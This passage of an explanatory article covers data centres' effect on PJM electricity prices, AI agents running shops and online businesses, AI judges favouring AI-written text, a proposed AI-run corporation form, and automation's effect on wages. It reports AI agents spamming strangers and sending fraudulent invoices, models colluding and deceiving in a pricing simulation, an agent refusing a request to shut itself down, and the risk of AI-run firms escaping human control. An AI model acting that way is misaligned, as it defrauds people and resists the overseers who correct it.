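The 9% leaves out any effect that data centres had on the prices of energy and transmission. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says they raised both. Energy prices caused over 60% of the rise in wholesale costs, from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. Data centres can't have caused all of that rise, because energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January 2026 and $40 in March, and the data centres were running in both months. Winter weather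 and fuel prices are more likely causes of such a spike, although data centres make it worse by adding to demand when supply is tight.

### How much of the cost is due to AI

Much of the demand behind these charges doesn't exist yet. The forecast for the July auction included 21,470 MW for data centres, 16,436 MW more than existing ones already used. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres in the previous auction, in December 2025, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of that was for data centres not yet built.

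Households are therefore competing with demand that is only forecast. PJM will need the capacity if the data centres open on time, but otherwise customers will have paid a scarcity price for a shortage that didn't happen. In the small grid, if the data centre were cancelled after the auction, existing customers would have to pay the whole $33,000 a day, minus whatever the operator could recover by selling the surplus. PJM holds smaller auctions later to adjust for new forecasts, but these don't change the price set in the main one.

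The forecasts were probably too high. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that in the summer of 2026 the utility company Exelon cut its forecast of highly probable data centres by 11,000 MW, which Maryland's consumer advocate compares to the whole state's peak demand. None of the seven Maryland projects in the relevant forecast had a formal agreement with a utility. PJM has since tightened its rules, and now counts a large new customer as firm only if the customer has made a financial commitment and has, for example, a contract for electricity service.

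The monitor's figure also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or process bank payments. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity use worldwide until 2030. Three quarters of $6.3 billion would be about $4.7 billion, but this is only a rough guide because AI's share of the growth in PJM may differ from its share worldwide.

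Customers also don't pay the full $16.4 billion. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts with them, so they either earn back as sellers what they pay as buyers, or pay an amount that doesn't depend on the auction price. PJM says this about its own total, and it also applies to the part attributed to data centres. New Jersey has little such protection. Lahvis and colleagues explain that the contracts behind the state's default electricity service have generally not protected customers against changes in capacity prices.

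The hardest question is how to divide responsibility between growing demand and slow construction. In its report on the December 2025 auction, PJM attributes the shortfall to both the surge in data centres and global supply chain problems. Lahvis and colleagues add that permits are slow, that equipment for gas-fired plants has become scarce and expensive, and that investors hesitate because they can't predict either data centre demand or PJM's future rules. The July auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, less than a tenth of the shortfall.

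In the small grid, existing customers would avoid the increase if the data centre stayed away, and nearly all of it if someone built a cheap new plant in time. One could therefore attribute the $25,000 to either the data centre or the missing plant. The monitor's method removes the data centres and leaves everything else unchanged, so it attributes the whole effect to them. That is a reasonable way to decide who should pay, because the data centres are the new customers. But it gives a one-sided account of the causes, because the same data centres would have raised prices much less on a grid where companies could build power plants quickly.

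Monitoring Analytics also takes a side in the dispute, since it wants PJM to move data centres into a separate auction. But according to Maryland's consumer advocate, PJM's board has acknowledged that rising data centre demand is a root cause of the supply gap and the higher costs. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand that PJM expected between 2024 and 2030. AI therefore seems likely to have added billions of dollars to the July charges, though probably less than $6.3 billion.

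### What it adds to a household's bill

The average American household uses roughly 900 kilowatt-hours (0.9 megawatt-hours) a month. At the monitor's $10.48 per megawatt-hour, data centres added about $9.40 a month to the cost of supplying that household in 2026. This assumes that the utility has no protection against the auction price and spreads its costs evenly over every kilowatt-hour.

A second estimate is based on peak demand. If the same household accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of the capacity its utility has to buy, that capacity cost about $2 a month at the 2024 price and will cost about $25 a month from June 2028. If data centres caused at most 38% of the new price, their share is at most $9.40 a month. The rest of the increase has other causes, such as the closure of old plants.

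Actual bills have risen by similar amounts in some places and hardly at all in others. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that in June 2025 New Jersey's regulator called PJM's capacity prices the main driver of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month. Those figures reflect the whole rise in capacity prices, including the part not due to data centres. Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, says customers there have been paying an additional $10 to $20 or more a month for capacity, but Maryland Matters, which reported his estimate, did not explain how he reached it. For the year from June 2026, his office expected bills to rise by $2.50 a month at one Maryland utility, Pepco, and fall by $3.36 at another, BGE, after credits.

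Nine dollars a month is about $110 a year, which a well-paid programmer may not notice but a pensioner with electric heating probably will. The people who pay are often not those who benefit. A county with many data centres can collect taxes from them, but PJM's capacity price usually applies across the whole region. In *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, Phillips recounts Lapp's complaint that Marylanders pay although hardly any of the data centres are in Maryland.

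*The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a projection by the consultancy ICF that bills for households and businesses in PJM's region could rise further, by up to 60% over five years. The projection depends partly on the same uncertain forecasts of how many data centres will open.

### Making data centres pay for their own supply

The price ceiling protects customers until May 2030, but it doesn't add to the electricity supply, and PJM warns that it can discourage investment in new plants. The other proposals are meant to separate data centres' demand from everybody else's.

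In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because a single auction sets the same price for all customers. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts. If a data centre never opened, other customers would then no longer pay for the capacity PJM had bought for it.

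Both ideas depend on the plants being new. Suppose the data centre in the small grid signs a contract with 10 MW of the existing plants that offered capacity at $30, and stays out of the common auction. The other customers still need 100 MW, which is all the capacity left, including the two old plants. They therefore pay $300 per megawatt per day, as before. If the data centre pays for 10 MW of new capacity instead, the price for everybody else stays at $50.

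The same problem arises when a data centre moves in next to an existing power plant and connects to it directly. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, largely upheld an earlier order about such customers. The order requires the grid operator PJM to offer them new kinds of grid service if they limit how much they draw from the grid (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load*, 2026). Limiting that draw reduces the strain on transmission lines but doesn't replace the capacity that the plant used to provide to others.

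A cheaper remedy may be for data centres to use less power for a few hours a year. PJM buys capacity for the hours of highest demand, so a data centre that reliably switches off or runs on its own generators in those hours adds little or nothing to the capacity PJM has to buy. In the small grid, the price would stay at $50 without any new plants. PJM has proposed rules of this kind for large new customers. In October 2026, FERC accepted its definition and register of such customers but rejected the rest of the package, which PJM may revise and resubmit.

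PJM's answer to the shortfall itself is a one-time "backstop" purchase of new capacity, up to the full 6,831 MW that is missing. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), each plant would receive the price it bid for up to 15 years, and the average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt per day. The plants would have to be running by the year that begins in June 2032, so some may open too late to relieve the shortage. Buying the full amount at the maximum average price would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

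On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC suspended the plan for five months, mainly because of how PJM wanted to divide the costs. PJM had proposed charging each local zone according to how fast its demand was growing, and FERC was concerned that this measure might miss large customers already included in the basic forecast. The Department of Energy then filed an unusual statement insisting that large users, not households, must pay for the supply they need (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

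PJM submitted a revised plan on 29 October that would divide the costs according to how much large customers' demand is forecast to grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028, and would begin buying on 1 March 2027. Households share a zone with the data centres, so charging the right zone isn't enough to protect them. PJM's original filing let each state decide which customers should pay, so a household's bill may depend on whether its state acts.

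The purchase may also be small. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that after utilities lowered their forecasts of large new customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800. If they are right, most of the shortage PJM set out to fill existed only in the forecast. But the lower forecasts don't reduce the $325 price that the July auction already set.

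PJM's next capacity auction is scheduled for 9 to 15 December 2026 and covers the year beginning in June 2029. The monitor has warned that data centre forecasts could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. On 27 November, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone the auction until PJM removes data centres from its forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. PJM opposes any delay. Paula Conboy, who chairs its board, argues that buying less capacity would endanger reliability after the last two auctions fell short. She also argues that the ceiling will keep costs from rising above their current level.

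Both sides have a point. If PJM counts the data centres in its forecast and they never open, households pay for capacity that nobody needs, but if it leaves them out and they open anyway, everybody shares the shortage. Letting PJM cut off new data centres first in an emergency would mostly solve this problem, because it could then leave them out of the forecast without putting households at risk.

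### Other grids and other scarce parts

Data centres affect PJM's customers so strongly because of its auction rules. PJM's system spreads the cost of new supply across all customers, whereas some other American markets require large new users to sign contracts that pay for it, according to the credit rating agency Moody's, quoted by Lichtenberg. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Their replies differ on whether a data centre has to bring its own power supply, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

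Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an IEA estimate that Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November, the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. The burden will be very uneven, with planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeding what the grids there can now support, though the IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of them. Delays in connecting to the grid limit growth and so protect other customers to some extent, but a data centre that is still waiting for a connection can already raise the price they pay, as PJM's customers have found.

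The IEA also lists shortages of memory chips among the limits on growth. AI servers compete with phones and laptops for these chips, and the same few manufacturers supply them all. If the manufacturers can't expand production quickly, AI companies' orders could raise the price of phones and computers, just as data centres raise the price of capacity. The manufacturers would keep most of the extra money, and people would pay it when they replaced a phone, whether or not they used AI.

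## AI agents that run shops and choose between offers

People place the bids in PJM's electricity auctions, even when the power is for AI, but elsewhere AI agents have begun to set prices, spend budgets and choose between offers themselves. One of the best-documented cases began with a small office refrigerator.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents handle real tasks, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and had a version of Claude run it for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude's instructions said that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

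The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on the office's messaging service. It could also email wholesalers and pay people by the hour to restock the shelves. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and supplied the workers, though the agent had no indication of who its wholesaler really was.

Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which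 had become popular in the office. Claudius bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

A buyer and a seller compete over price, and in this case the customers won because they kept what Claudius gave away. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too ready to agree.

The second trial, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was that Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

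Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's involvement.

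Odd requests from customers could still lead both agents into mistakes. The agents nearly signed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract American law has banned since 1958. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

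The agents became profitable late and with help. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the vending machine much better, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

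Claudius's instructions called it the owner, but a model can't legally own anything. Anthropic doesn't say who kept the profit, which presumably went to one of the two companies. Those companies could also stop the agent. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so every purchase had to go through a person. When it announced after a bogus vote that an employee named Mihir was now chief executive, the people overseeing the experiment removed him and gave the post to Cash.

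Andon Labs later let Fortune's journalists test another agent, Vendo. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal is less alarming than it looks because the journalist was a customer, and a shop assistant who won't resign when a customer demands it isn't defying the owner. In a proper test, Andon Labs would have given the order.

### A store, a café and fifteen websites

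Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired two people. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so it bears the losses and would keep any profit. Its founders say they want to measure what AI can do, not to build a chain of shops.

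The store has few customers. In September, an SFGate reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. It had $60,000 of its $100,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* cites a New York Times report that the store had lost $62,000 after about four months. That would leave $38,000, so the two figures probably count different costs. Rent alone was $37,500 for five months. A human manager with so few customers would have lost money too.

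Luna's staff describe it as a lenient and forgetful boss. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the store, and workers arrived late 27 times without consequences. In August, however, it fired someone for being late, leaving the counter and charging snacks to the store's card. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. The store would not exist without the experiment, so no manager lost a job to Luna, and the workers gained jobs.

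Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Baristas make the coffee, while an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini when the café opened, hires staff and orders supplies. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time set-up costs. In November it still had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café earned. Cheaper AI would reduce that loss, but the café would still need more customers and have to pay its baristas.

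A newer test used businesses with no rent or staff to pay. On 30 November 2026, three of the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each launched five online businesses that they had devised themselves. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web browser, and humans were not allowed to help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, with an average loss of $89, but made no sales. Few human founders would have made a profit within 77 hours either, so the results are weak evidence of what these businesses could earn in a year.

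One of the 15 businesses, a translation service called Translated by Tomorrow, made one sale and lost $104, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. If its customer would otherwise have hired the freelance translator whose client stopped sending her manuals, she would have lost a job to a business that was itself losing money. The gain would have gone to the customer and to whoever sold the business its advertising and software. An AI-run business can therefore take sales from people without making a profit, as long as somebody covers its losses. Andon Labs risked $15,000 in this test, but an investor who hoped to dominate a market later could cover far larger losses for years.

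The rules of that test barred the agents from contacting strangers to sell to them. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows why such a rule is useful. Seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once and disabled the email accounts.

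Agents that learn to make money may do so at their customers' expense. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which several models operate competing vending machines. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article on the company's new platform for AI-run businesses, reports that some models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, colluded or deceived others. Buyers pay more when sellers agree on prices, whether the sellers are people or AI systems. Anthropic used the findings to adjust the training of a later model, which deceived less.

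Petersson expects the danger to existing firms to come from companies with almost no people. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson estimates that AI could replace the people running a vending business now, a retailer like Walmart in about two years and health care in perhaps five. Judging by his own shops, the later dates are guesses. He acknowledges that his agents do best in simple businesses, and Vendo lost track of several orders when Fortune's journalists sent it dozens of requests at once. But models have improved very quickly, and the vending machine went from losses to regular profits within a year.

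### Language models as judges

An agent that buys things decides which sellers get the money. Much of its information about a product comes from the seller's description, so sellers have a reason to write whatever gets their product chosen.

*AI–AI Bias*, a 2025 paper in PNAS by Walter Laurito and colleagues, reports experiments on this with product listings, abstracts of scientific papers and plot summaries of films. Each item had its original description, written by a person, and another written by a language model. The researchers asked models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, to choose between the two. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice. The table shows how often each group chose the AI version when GPT-4 had written it.

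| Item | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human judges' choices are a rough measure of how good the descriptions were. The judges also tended to choose the AI version for papers and films, so part of the models' preference there may reflect better writing. For products, however, the models overwhelmingly chose descriptions that most of the judges rejected. There were only thirteen judges, and they may not resemble the shoppers an agent would buy for.

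In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, also from 2025, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang had language models compare human-written résumés with versions that models had generated. The models usually preferred résumés they had written over human-written ones and those from other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. This gap was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting.

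### What a modest preference does to an applicant

Suppose two equally qualified people apply for the same 20 jobs. One writes her own résumé, and the other uses the AI model that 16 of the employers use to screen applications. At the other four, people read the résumés. The AI-written résumé has a 10% chance of being shortlisted by each employer, and the human-written one has the same chance at the four where people decide. At the 16 that use AI, the human-written résumé's chance is about 8.1% (10 ÷ 1.23) if AI text has a 23% advantage, or 6.25% if the advantage is 60%.

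| Résumé | Average number of shortlists | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the screening model | 2.0 | 12% |
| Human-written, 23% advantage for AI | 1.7 | 17% |
| Human-written, 60% advantage for AI | 1.4 | 23% |

With the smaller preference, the applicant loses about one shortlist in seven, and she can't see it happen. The larger one nearly doubles her risk of hearing from nobody. If only two of the 20 employers used AI, the larger preference would raise that risk only from 12% to 13%.

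The table's figures hold only if each employer decides independently, which is unlikely if 16 of them use the same model. In the extreme case, all 16 either shortlist a given résumé or reject it. The applicant who wrote her own résumé then has a 60% chance of reaching no shortlist, and the applicant who used AI has a 59% chance. The average number of shortlists per applicant stays the same, but they go to fewer applicants. Sharing one screening model can therefore shut out more people than the model's preference for its own writing does, and it affects applicants who use AI almost as much as those who don't.

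### How far this is bias against people

An employer wants to hire the better accountant, so when two applicants are equally qualified, a preference for the wording of one résumé doesn't help the employer choose, even if that résumé is better written. The same applies to a shopper comparing two descriptions of the same toaster. AI-written text may be better, since general readers also preferred AI passages to those of trained writers in the experiments on imitating famous authors.

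Models also favour certain positions in a list, often the first. This can't explain the results in the PNAS paper, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders. Suppose a model picks whatever comes first in half of all pairs and the AI text in the other half. Over both orders, it will choose the AI text 75% of the time (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100%), which understates its preference for AI text in the pairs where position doesn't decide the choice. Outside the laboratory, an agent usually sees the options in only one order, and a seller at the top of the list may gain more from that position than another seller gains from an AI-written description.

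Applicants can use AI too. If the applicant in the example had the same model rewrite her résumé, her disadvantage would disappear. The preference benefits other people with AI tools, so at present this is competition between people. It would become competition with AI-run businesses if those businesses wrote their own offers and other agents did the buying.

Once all applicants use the same model, none of them has an advantage, because the number of places on the shortlist is fixed, but they all now need the model to compete. They also have to guess which model each employer uses, since models rate their own writing above that of other models. The companies that sell the models gain both applicants and employers as customers. Employers may learn less about applicants, because a clumsy letter and a careful one look alike after the same model has rewritten them.

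Employers can do more about this than applicants can. Xu, Li and Jiang found that simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own writing reduced the bias by more than half. An employer could also have one model rewrite all the résumés in the same format before another compares them, or ask applicants for facts and work samples instead of prose. Neither method prevents the errors employers share because they use the same screening model. To prevent those, some employers would have to use different models or have people read a random sample of the rejected applications.

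The quality of a person's own agent can matter as much as the preferences of someone else's agent. In April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell second-hand goods for 69 employees, with real money and no human intervention. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and prices clearly differed between them, but the participants couldn't tell. Someone with a weak agent may therefore keep losing money to people with better ones and see no reason to replace it.

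### A company run by AI

The agents in these cases spend somebody else's money. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI agents would run it and could hold assets in its name, and it could sign contracts and go to court like any company. Traditional company law assumes human managers. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

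The proposal is meant to solve a problem of identification. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. A court would want to know which human to hold liable, which Arbel and colleagues call the problem of thin identity. Where no human could have prevented the harm, the law would have to deter the agents themselves, which requires being able to tell one lasting agent from another, or what they call thick identity.

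An A-corp would have a digital certificate, and only actions carrying it would legally count as the company's own. The A-corp would need identifiable human owners, so courts could trace those actions to them. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate limited powers to other agents. Because the manager would need the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, it would have a reason to delegate only to agents that share them. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their assets and fail. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect, the surviving A-corps would behave as coherent agents that respond to fines, whether or not they are conscious.

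The false invoices in the Bottleneck Labs experiment show why the assets matter. Suppose 5% of the strangers had paid, which would have brought in about $620 of the $12,431. If the law imposes a $5,000 fine and catches one such scheme in five, the expected penalty is $1,000, and a competent agent that manages $50,000 will leave the invoices unsent. An agent with only $300 can't lose more than $300, so its expected penalty is $60 and the fraud still pays. Fines deter only those who have something to lose. (The agents in that experiment may not have reasoned this carefully about anything.)

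But the same assets could accumulate outside human control. Arbel and colleagues list "AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment" among the objections to their proposal. Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the decisions and institutions that govern their lives. An A-corp has no retirement to pay for and no heirs. One that starts with $1 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests everything has about $10.8 million after 25 years. One that pays half its profits to its owners has about $3.4 million, so the first can outbid it for electricity, computing power or land.

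Human ownership is a partial answer. The $10.8 million legally belongs to the shareholders, but its value to them depends on whether they can get at it. Shareholders of ordinary companies also let managers reinvest profits, and often benefit from it, but they can replace the directors or sell their shares to someone who will. An owner who can't follow what an AI manager is doing, and who fears that interfering will let rivals get ahead, may go decades without intervening. The selection that Arbel and colleagues rely on could make this worse because it favours companies that keep their resources, including money they could pay to shareholders.

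None of the AI-run shops comes close to such growth, and most still need somebody to cover their losses. But the rules would be easier to write before A-corps become rich. A law could let owners revoke the certificate at any time, require A-corps to pay them a minimum share of profits each year, and limit how much one A-corp may hold. It would also have to settle who the owners are. If a few people hold most of the shares, these rules would keep the wealth under human control but still leave everyone else without it.

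## Working horses and the limits of comparative advantage

If AI systems become better than people at running shops, writing novels and doing office work, people may have little left to sell at a good price. Economists have compared this to what happened to working horses, which machines almost entirely replaced in the United States within about forty years.

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, three or four on the average farm, according to White's history of the farm tractor. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Horses outside farms declined sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. According to official figures cited by Southeast AgNet (2026), farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, by which time tractors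 outnumbered the 4.1 million remaining horses and mules.

Tractors replaced horses one task at a time. Early models could plough but were too heavy and too low to cultivate growing corn or cotton, so farmers kept horses for that. From the mid-1920s, general-purpose tractors could cultivate these crops too, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

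Horses also stayed in use because they became cheaper. After inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Yet the number of working-age horses and mules did not peak until 1923, so a count of working animals alone would not have revealed the collapse in their value. Breeders raised fewer foals as the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of rearing one. In 1940, federally inspected meat plants killed only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms.

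Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, applied the comparison to people in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). He predicted that human labour would lose its place as the most important factor in production, as horses had lost theirs in farming. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he had also warned against taking comfort from rising productivity. If 20 horses bring in a harvest, and some years later 2 horses and a few tractors bring in the same harvest, the harvest per horse has risen tenfold. By this measure, the productivity of horses was highest just before farmers got rid of them.

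### Why a person can still find work

The standard reply to Leontief is the theory of comparative advantage, which economists developed to explain trade between countries. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than the other party would. Even a party that is worse at every task has a comparative advantage in at least one.

Suppose the freelance translator could also check engineering drawings, and an AI system is better than she is at both.

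| | Pages translated per hour | Drawings checked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 4 | 1 |
| AI system | 40 | 100 |

The AI system could check 2.5 drawings in the time it takes to translate a page. The translator could check only a quarter of a drawing in the time she takes to translate a page, so she has the comparative advantage in translation, although the system is ten times as fast.

At first there is only one such system, and it is busy all day. Customers pay $10 for each drawing it checks, so an hour of its time is worth $1,000. Its owner also needs 32 pages translated. The system could do this in 48 minutes, but the owner would lose $800 in checking fees. The translator needs eight hours, in which she could otherwise earn $80 by checking drawings herself. Any fee between $80 and $800 leaves both of them better off, so she can earn between $10 and $100 an hour translating for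 the owner, even though the system is faster than she is at both tasks.

### When computing becomes cheap

Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the system for $20 an hour, including chips and electricity. Owners will add copies as long as each one earns more than that. Customers run out of drawings that are worth $10 to check, and the price falls until a copy earns $20 an hour. Checking then costs 20 cents a drawing and translation 50 cents a page, so the translator, who finishes four pages an hour, earns $2 an hour.

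She still has a comparative advantage in translation, since checking drawings would bring in only 20 cents an hour. She can also find plenty of work if she charges slightly less than the machine. But she now earns at most $16 for an eight-hour day, which won't cover food and housing if they cost $50 a day. She can use comparative advantage to choose her work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

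As in Čapek's play, cheaper goods would make up for the low wage only if prices fell far enough. Food and housing prices would have to fall by more than two-thirds, which is unlikely for rent in a crowded city because nobody can make more land there.

Horses had the same problem with land. A mature farm horse needed the crops from about three acres a year, however little its work was worth. As tractors replaced horses, the cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers could use the rest to grow food and fibre for people. A farmer who could earn more from those three acres than from a horse's work had little reason to keep the horse, even if it could still pull a cart.

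### Noah Smith's case and his exception

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than they are at every task, because the supply of computing is limited. In his example, a given amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value by replacing a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in that hour, but it still makes sense to leave the medical work to her and use the computing for engineering. Smith adds that a society made very rich by AI could afford to pay her far more than doctors earn today.

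Many of his critics replied that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so there is always something better to do with computing than replace the doctor. He is right that using computing always has an opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use, but that cost can fall. In the translator's case it fell from $1,000 an hour to $20, because owners kept adding copies until the best remaining use was worth only $20. Smith's argument therefore holds only if demand keeps growing faster than supply, or if something keeps limiting supply. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his post, objects more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions change too much. A fixed supply of computing is one such assumption.

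Smith himself makes an important exception. He writes that horses lost out because they competed with other uses for scarce resources, mainly urban land and the time people spent caring for them. For people and AI, the scarce resource would be energy. If producing more computing took only more energy, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could no longer afford fuel or food. Comparative advantage would not protect them, because it relies on a limit that applies only to AI. Households near data centres already pay somewhat more for electricity, but Smith is describing a price so high that people could starve.

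He considers this outcome unlikely because governments would probably step in and chips are hard to make. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy isn't the main limit on computing. Rock's law is weak evidence that computing will stay scarce. Computing became far cheaper during the same decades in which factories became more expensive, because each new generation of factories produced much more of it.

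When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, Smith stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. He now sees his argument as a case for laws that keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need. Such laws would leave more energy for households and, by keeping computing scarce, support the wages of people whom AI could otherwise replace.

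### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Economic models can show how far wages would fall and under what assumptions. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, as wiring and roofing do in building a house, so the economy needs some of each.

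At first, automation raises wages. Machines do the easy tasks in large quantities, which makes the tasks that only people can do scarcer and more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, the same stock of machines is spread across more kinds of work, and people crowd into the few tasks that remain. Eventually labour is no longer scarcer than machines, and a worker earns only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work.

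Wages can start to fall long before machines can do every task. If machines and people could do equal amounts of work, wages would start to fall when machines can do half of all tasks. If machines could do ten times as much work as people, the threshold would be 91%. Building more machines therefore delays the fall in wages, and whether wages fall depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

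| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly with output, which grows 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

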